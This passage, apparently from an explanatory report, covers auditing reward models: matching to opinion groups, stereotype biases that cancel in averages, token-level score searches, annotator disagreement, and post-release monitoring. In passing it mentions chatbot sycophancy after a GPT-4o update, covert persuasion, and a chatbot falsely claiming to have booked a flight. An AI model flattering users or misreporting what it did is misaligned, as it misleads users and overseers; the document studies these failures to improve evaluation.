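### Whose opinions the scores resemble

Another kind of audit compares a reward model's scores with the opinions of social groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Elle used an exponential formula to turn the scores into percentages, as if each reward model were a population choosing between the answers, and then measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 groups, on a scale from 0 (as different as possible) to 1 (identical).

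The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups. The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference and often made the match slightly worse.

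Some of this pattern may come from the measure itself. If a reward model gives four answers on a scale the same score, each gets 25%. That perfectly matches a group split evenly between the four answers, but gets only 0.5 for a group whose members all choose the answer at one end. Reward models that score answers nearly equally will therefore appear to agree with the most divided groups. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, so the results may not hold for newer reward models.

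A close match between a reward model's scores and a group's opinions doesn't show that the chatbot will serve that group well, either. Someone whose opinion on immigration scores highly may still get bad advice about tax. The audit is more useful as a warning that a chatbot may give one side's opinion on questions where it should set out several.

### Biases that cancel out

Benchmarks of general quality contain few questions about social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on pairs of sentences that continue a short text about a person. One sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. A reward model with no preference either way would score the second sentence higher half the time. A leading reward model with 8 billion parameters came very close to that overall:

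| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share of pairs in which it preferred the sentence against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Occupation | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The total looks neutral only because the reward model avoided stereotypes about race and religion and favoured those about occupation and gender. Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none clearly did the reverse.

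Choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score would not have avoided this. Across 24 models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with greater accuracy at recognising safe and moral responses (rank correlation 0.80), and with more avoidance of stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance but doesn't suggest that higher-scoring models are less biased. Benchmark scores didn't reliably predict occupational bias either. Even the results for race and religion mostly reflected differences between families of language models, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from pretraining.

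A single test for gender bias isn't enough. In one test, a reward model showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in using "he" or "she", but in another it favoured gender stereotypes in about two thirds of the pairs. Both results can be correct, because opposite preferences, such as "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, cancel out in an average over many occupations.

The wording of a test prompt can make a reward model appear to fail, so a developer should try several wordings before concluding that the model is at fault. One reward model that was good at avoiding stereotypes preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one 56% of the time, but this fell to about 13% when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text. In another test, a leading reward model picked the more pleasant of two situations 42% of the time,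 and 69% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation.

### Looking for failures that nobody has thought of

The tests so far can only find failures that somebody thought to test for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more widely by having ten reward models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or word fragment) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model had a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

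A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest score to "love" and a Llama-based one to "freedom", much the same difference as in the later study of inherited values. More worryingly, the Llama-based model gave its second-lowest score to "homosexuals", which it ranked among answers that were mostly fragments of computer code.

The researchers also compared the reward models with volunteers on a website who had ranked 7,530 people, things and ideas. "Black people" came about 200th in the volunteers' ranking and about 6,600th in the average reward model's. The volunteers were not a representative sample of the public, but a gap this large is still worth investigating.

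A reward model can give a group a low score without treating the group as bad. In a search of slightly longer answers, the word "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. A model that treated the group as bad should have scored the word highly as the worst thing, so the two low scores suggest that it penalises any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, because the names of such groups appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected. A chatbot trained on these scores might avoid the subject even when a user asks an ordinary question about history, though the researchers did not train one to test this.

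Most chatbot responses are also longer than one word, so a strange score for a single word may have no effect in a full response. A developer can use the list to identify possible problems, then test each one in realistic conversations.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two full responses and suggest features, such as a confident opening, that might explain why the reward model scored one higher. To test a suggestion, the method adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall.

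Both changes worked as predicted for 38% to 48% of the suggestions, depending on the reward model and the language model that wrote the explanations. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would pass by luck. The method is better than guesswork, but more than half of its explanations fail its own test. A developer should rely on the measured changes in score, not on how convincing an explanation sounds. Someone still has to decide whether a feature that passes is a fault, since responses with it may deserve a higher score.

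### Why totals are not enough

Averages can hide disagreement about which response is right, as well as biases that cancel out. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reexamined the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses from six chatbots. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, or about 265, the crowdworkers and the experts preferred different responses.

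Ranking the six chatbots by how often they won gave exactly the same order with either set of judges. Reversals in a chatbot's favour largely offset reversals against it, so changing the judges typically moved its win rate by only about 2 percentage points. Even so, the identical order was partly luck. Two of the chatbots were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimated how often a change of judges would alter the order somewhere in longer rankings that covered the same range of win rates:

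| Chatbots in the ranking | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

The reversals don't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose all four people come from the same population, and each independently picks the better response 82% of the time. Ignoring ties, when the members of each pair agree with each other, the two pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Repeating questions, or giving the same items to a second pair of crowdworkers, would help show how much of the disagreement is random.

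A reward model learns from individual labels, and a stable ranking doesn't show that those labels are reliable. The choice of human judges also affects how developers validate language models as substitutes for people. All three language models Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A claim that an automated judge agrees with people 80% of the time is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies which people.

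Results for each item also show where a reward model makes errors. Two models could both get 900 of 1,000 items right, one making scattered mistakes and the other failing all 100 questions about drug doses. Only the first might be acceptable in a medical chatbot. A new version of a model could also correct 50 errors and introduce 50 new ones without changing the total, and the developer would need the item results to notice.

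Results by group are necessary for the same reason, as the coffee study's figures for its worst-off group showed. But small groups give imprecise results. The stereotype test has 78 pairs about religion, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 would take nearly 400 pairs. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 60 groups at the usual 5% significance level and none of them really differs, about three will still appear to differ. The developer can limit false alarms by choosing the most important groups in advance and checking any alarm on new data. Both kinds of result depend on keeping each annotator's original label, because nobody can recover it from a majority vote.

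### What developers can learn after release

Thumbs ratings show how users feel about a response they have just read. A sudden fall in ratings after an update is a quick sign that something is wrong, and breaking the ratings down by topic can show where to look. The share of ratings that are positive is harder to interpret, because most users may never click. If half of all users are pleased, and pleased users are twice as likely to click as displeased ones, 67% of the clicks will be positive. Ratings also can't reveal errors that users don't notice or flattery that they enjoy.

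In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, that is good evidence that the update caused the difference. But the test can detect only changes in what the developer measures. OpenAI's test of the GPT‑4o update mostly measured approval, so it was a poor check for sycophancy.

Even with the right measure, rare harms require very large tests. Suppose an update raises the share of users who suffer a serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the developer would need about 23,500 users on each version and a way of recognising every case. Many harms also take too long to appear in a short test.

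Complaints can reveal a problem that no test was designed to find, because users describe it in their own words. They don't show how common the problem is, since the developer rarely knows how many people had the same experience and said nothing. They can also have several causes at once, as when users who missed GPT‑4o were also unhappy about lower usage limits. People who are satisfied with bad advice won't complain about it, and neither will third parties who never learn that a chatbot helped someone harm them.

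**Long-term follow-up** comes closest to measuring benefit. A developer could ask users months later whether they regret acting on the chatbot's advice or have come to depend on it. This needs a comparison group that kept the old version, because people's lives change for many other reasons. The survey also has to include people who stopped using the chatbot, because if those it harmed have left, asking only current users will make the chatbot look better than it is. Tracking users' activity is a poor substitute for asking them, as the experiment on covert persuasion showed.

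For some tasks, the developer can check the result directly. If a chatbot says it has booked a flight, the airline's records show whether it did. Checking even a random sample of such claims would catch failures that clicks and surveys miss, because the user may not have discovered the problem yet.

### Whether laboratory tests predict users' experience

In OpenAI's 2025 measurements, sycophancy fell nearly as much from GPT‑4o to GPT‑5 in the company's offline test as it did in early data from real traffic. An offline test was therefore roughly accurate for this failure, once OpenAI had added one. But the evidence is a single comparison by the company that made both models, and it measured how often the chatbot was sycophantic, not whether users were better off.

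The studies of reward-model benchmarks provide less direct evidence. Malik and colleagues, Lai and colleagues and *Nemotron-Cascade* all judge the trained chatbots by their scores on other benchmarks, so their results can't show whether a reward model with a higher score leads to better outcomes for users. The audits of opinions and stereotypes provide even less direct evidence, because Elle and Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models without training chatbots on them. A bias in a reward model's scores could grow during training, or disappear if the chatbot rarely writes the kind of response that triggers it.

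A more informative study would train otherwise identical chatbots against a range of reward models, assign users to them at random, and follow those users for several months. The researchers could then see which laboratory tests had predicted the outcomes, both overall and for each group. They would need considerably more than six reward models, because even a useless test could rank six well by luck.
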